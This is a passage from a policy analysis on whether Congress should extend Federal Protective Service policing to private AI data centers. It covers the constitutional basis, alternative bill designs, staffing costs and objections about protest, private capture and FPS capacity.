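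Other proposals would study the problem first. The *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), which Representative Suhas Subramanyam introduced in May, would give DHS 180 days to identify data centers that should be treated as critical infrastructure and to send Congress a strategy for defending them. At a House hearing in late April, Representative Andy Ogles complained that the current framework does not make clear which agency is responsible for data center security, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress questions whether AI data centers should be declared critical infrastructure* (2026). In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) called for a single federal framework to update data center security, an approach that could leave the guarding to the companies.

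Two amendments offered to the annual defense bill in June would assign work to the Defense Department instead. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), from Representative Erin Houchin, would have the department build and test prototype data centers whose security, including physical security, can withstand foreign governments. The other would have the department consider running its own secure, centralized project to develop advanced AI. 10 U.S.C. 2672 would cover a data center under the department's control, so Congress would not need to amend section 1315 to protect it.

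Congress also worked on FPS itself, but not on the property it covers. The House passed a bill in March on warning tenants about threats to federal buildings, according to Bill Sponsor's *Federal Building Threat Notification Act* (2026), and a Senate committee reported its own version in August. TechRadar's *‘Our corrupt, AI-addicted President cannot be allowed to sacrifice our federal lands’* reported that month on a separate bill that would permanently ban AI data centers from federal land. Building on federal land is now the easiest way for a developer to get federal protection, and the bill would remove that option.

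### The constitutional basis

Congress needs a constitutional power for each law it passes, and the one it usually relies on to guard federal buildings, the Property Clause, does not cover private ones. The clause lets Congress make rules about property "belonging to the United States", including rules about some conduct on neighboring land. In *Camfield v. United States* (1897), the Supreme Court upheld an order to remove fences on private land because they enclosed public land and so harmed the government's property. That reasoning does not extend to the theft of a developer's model weights, which harms the developer's property rather than the government's.

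The commerce power is a much better basis for the amendment. Congress may regulate interstate commerce and activities that substantially affect it. A data center that sells computing or access to AI models to customers in other states is plainly part of interstate commerce. The federal arson law rests on the same power, and in *Russell v. United States* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that law to a two-unit apartment building because the owner rented it out.

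Congress's power over commerce has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a ban on guns near schools, partly because carrying a gun near a school was not an economic activity and the law did not require a link to commerce in each case. The sample definition therefore includes the words "used in or affecting interstate commerce", which would matter most for a laboratory that trains models only for its own research. A court would probably uphold the designation of such a site because it still buys chips and power in a national market, but the government would have to show the link.

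Posting guards is a step further removed from regulating commerce, but the Constitution also lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers. If Congress can make it a crime to bomb a data center, it can very likely pay officers to prevent the bombing. Congress could also cite its defense powers, especially for a site the military relies on.

The commerce power would not let Congress order the local sheriff to help, because the Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot make state and local officers carry out a federal program. Agreements under subsection (e) would therefore still need the consent of the state or local government, regardless of what the facility's owner wanted.

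### Three versions of the bill

Congress does not have to adopt every change. A narrow bill could authorize only short visits by FPS officers, while a broad one could turn private guards into a limited federal police force.

| | Short details | Permanent officer posts | Empowered guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill changes | New paragraph in (d), plus payment | Definition, all six property clauses, consent and payment | The same, plus a new subsection on guards |
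| Who is at the gate | FPS officers, for weeks at a time | FPS officers, all year | Contract guards, with officers on call |
| Who can make federal arrests | Officers | Officers | Officers, and guards within set limits |
| Likely scale | A few sites facing a specific threat | One or two large campuses | Perhaps dozens of sites |

The bill for short details would need one sentence beyond the new paragraph in (d): "An officer on such a detail is performing official duties under this section." Without it, there would still be a mismatch between the duty and (b)(1), though a smaller one. The bill could limit each detail to 90 days and let the Secretary extend it only while a specific threat lasted. Short details would do little against an insider who waited for the officers to leave.

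Permanent officer posts would give the clearest legal authority, because everyone at the gate would be a federal officer under existing guidelines, but they would also use up available officers fastest.

The bill for empowered guards is closest to how FPS works now. Its extra subsection might say, "The Secretary may authorize a contractor's employees to carry firearms at a covered private facility and to arrest a person there for a federal felony." Congress should require training like NASA's and, as in the Atomic Energy Act, allow arrests only of people who are in the area of the offense or fleeing directly from it. It would also have to decide whether guards could arrest people for stealing the company's own information, the crime that worries developers most. Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor NASA's statute allows such arrests, and without them the new power would be of little use against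 that theft.

Short details look like the better first step, because they would give Congress some evidence about demand and cost and would be easy to end. FPS has too few officers to provide constant protection at many sites. If Congress already knows that it wants such protection, it would have to choose between empowered FPS guards and company guards under a law like section 161A, who would not need section 1315.

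### What the posts would take

A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of cover a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, sickness and training raise that to about five, so ten posts take about 50 people. A large campus could easily use ten posts to cover two gates, a loading dock, several data hall entrances and a patrol.

If all 50 were FPS officers, they would make up more than 5 percent of a force of about 900, or more than 6 percent of the 776 officers in the October 2025 count. They would equal about a tenth of the 497 inspectors.

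Contract guards are easier to add. According to GAO, FPS spent $1.7 billion on about 13,000 guards in fiscal year 2024, or roughly $131,000 per guard.

| | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One guard | $1.7 billion ÷ 13,000 | About $131,000 |
| One continuous post | 5 guards | About $650,000 |
| One campus | 10 posts, 50 guards | About $6.5 million |
| Twenty campuses | 200 posts, 1,000 guards | About $131 million |

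These figures may be low. Some of the 13,000 guards probably work part time, in which case a full-time guard costs more than the average. A guard with arrest powers would also need more training and probably higher pay.

Officers would cost more. The White House budget gives FPS $481 million for its own operations, or roughly $310,000 for each of its about 1,550 staff, including overhead. At that rate, fifty officers would cost about $15.5 million a year.

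A developer could afford either. The Daily Caller News Foundation quoted BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, as putting the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $50 billion to $75 billion. Fifty contract guards would cost about 0.01 percent of the lower figure each year. FPS staffing would become a constraint long before the developer's budget did.

### Objections to extending FPS

Critics of FPS think section 1315 gives it too much discretion. The Brennan Center wants Congress to narrow the law by returning FPS to on-site work at federally owned and leased buildings, ending cross-designation, and deleting the other-activities clause. Because the law has so few internal limits, adding a new class of property could give FPS even more discretion.

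Congress could answer part of this by deleting the other-activities clause in the same bill, so that the Secretary could protect private sites only through the new procedure. It could also adopt the Brennan Center's proposal for a public annual report that covers, among other things, every FPS support agreement with a private entity. The law would then cover more property but give the Secretary less discretion. This trade seems worthwhile, although it depends on Congress passing both the expansion and the limits.

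Protest is a harder problem, because many people dislike data centers. Only 33 percent of Americans support their rapid development, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Protests at a Social Security office are usually about something other than the office, but the people outside a data center may be neighbors protesting against the noise, the water use or the building itself, and FPS would be working for the company they oppose.

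FPS's record on protest is concerning. The Brennan Center describes internal emails from 2011 in which an FPS regional director asked about Occupy Wall Street activity throughout New England, not only at federal buildings. In Michigan, an inspector asked for intelligence to justify an FPS presence. If FPS earned fees from data centers, it would have a similar reason to find threats near them.

Congress could leave the sidewalks to local police, exempt private sites from the Part 139 rule on loud noise, and forbid FPS to collect information on lawful opposition to a data center. These limits would help with what officers do in public but would do less about undisclosed monitoring, which outsiders often learn of years later. The effect on protest is therefore the best reason to prefer short-term assignments of officers or company guards.

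Others object to using public force to benefit private companies. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Cotton's bill would create "a federally subsidized security perimeter" for the most powerful technology companies. If owners paid the full cost, there would be no subsidy. Supporters could add that a hostile government's theft of a dangerous model would also harm the public, much as an attack on a nuclear plant would.

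Officers may start to treat the company as their employer, especially if it pays for their services. From the 1860s to the 1930s, Pennsylvania gave police powers to officers paid by coal and iron companies, which used them against strikers. Today, a company might use officers to stop an engineer from taking documents about safety problems to a regulator. The bill should say that officers take orders only from DHS and may not enforce workplace rules or take sides in a labor dispute. It should also protect people who lawfully report wrongdoing.

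The most practical objection is that FPS has little capacity to spare. It already has trouble filling guard posts at federal offices, and GAO still listed all four of its 2025 recommendations on guard oversight as open after DHS's updates in May 2026. Congress could forbid any detail that left a federal building below its required level of protection, and let FPS use the owners' payments to hire new staff. But recruiting and training take time. If data centers and federal offices were threatened at the same time, the restriction on details would keep officers away from the data centers when their owners most wanted them.

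In 1984, a Reagan White House working group proposed guidelines that help to weigh these objections. The group worried that too many agencies were acquiring police powers. Under its guidelines, an agency seeking such powers would have to show that it could not do an essential job properly without them, that existing police agencies could not meet the need, that it had adequate safeguards, and that the benefits outweighed the harm. In a memo kept in *JGR/Cabinet Council on Legal Policy* (1984), John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and now Chief Justice, did not object to the approach and called the spread of these powers "a dangerous trend".

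FPS already has police powers, but extending them to private property raises the same questions. A data center near a city, with trained company guards and quick local police, would probably fail the test because the guards and police can meet the need. The case is much stronger for a site that is an hour from the nearest deputy and holds model weights a foreign government wants. Even there, FPS would have to show better safeguards than it has so far.

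Any such bill would face a skeptical Congress. In the week of the November 2026 elections, Federal News Network's *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats were planning to investigate the department over issues including ICE's rapid growth and staff cuts at CISA. Members who want to rein in DHS are unlikely to give its police authority over a new class of property without strict limits on what officers may do there.
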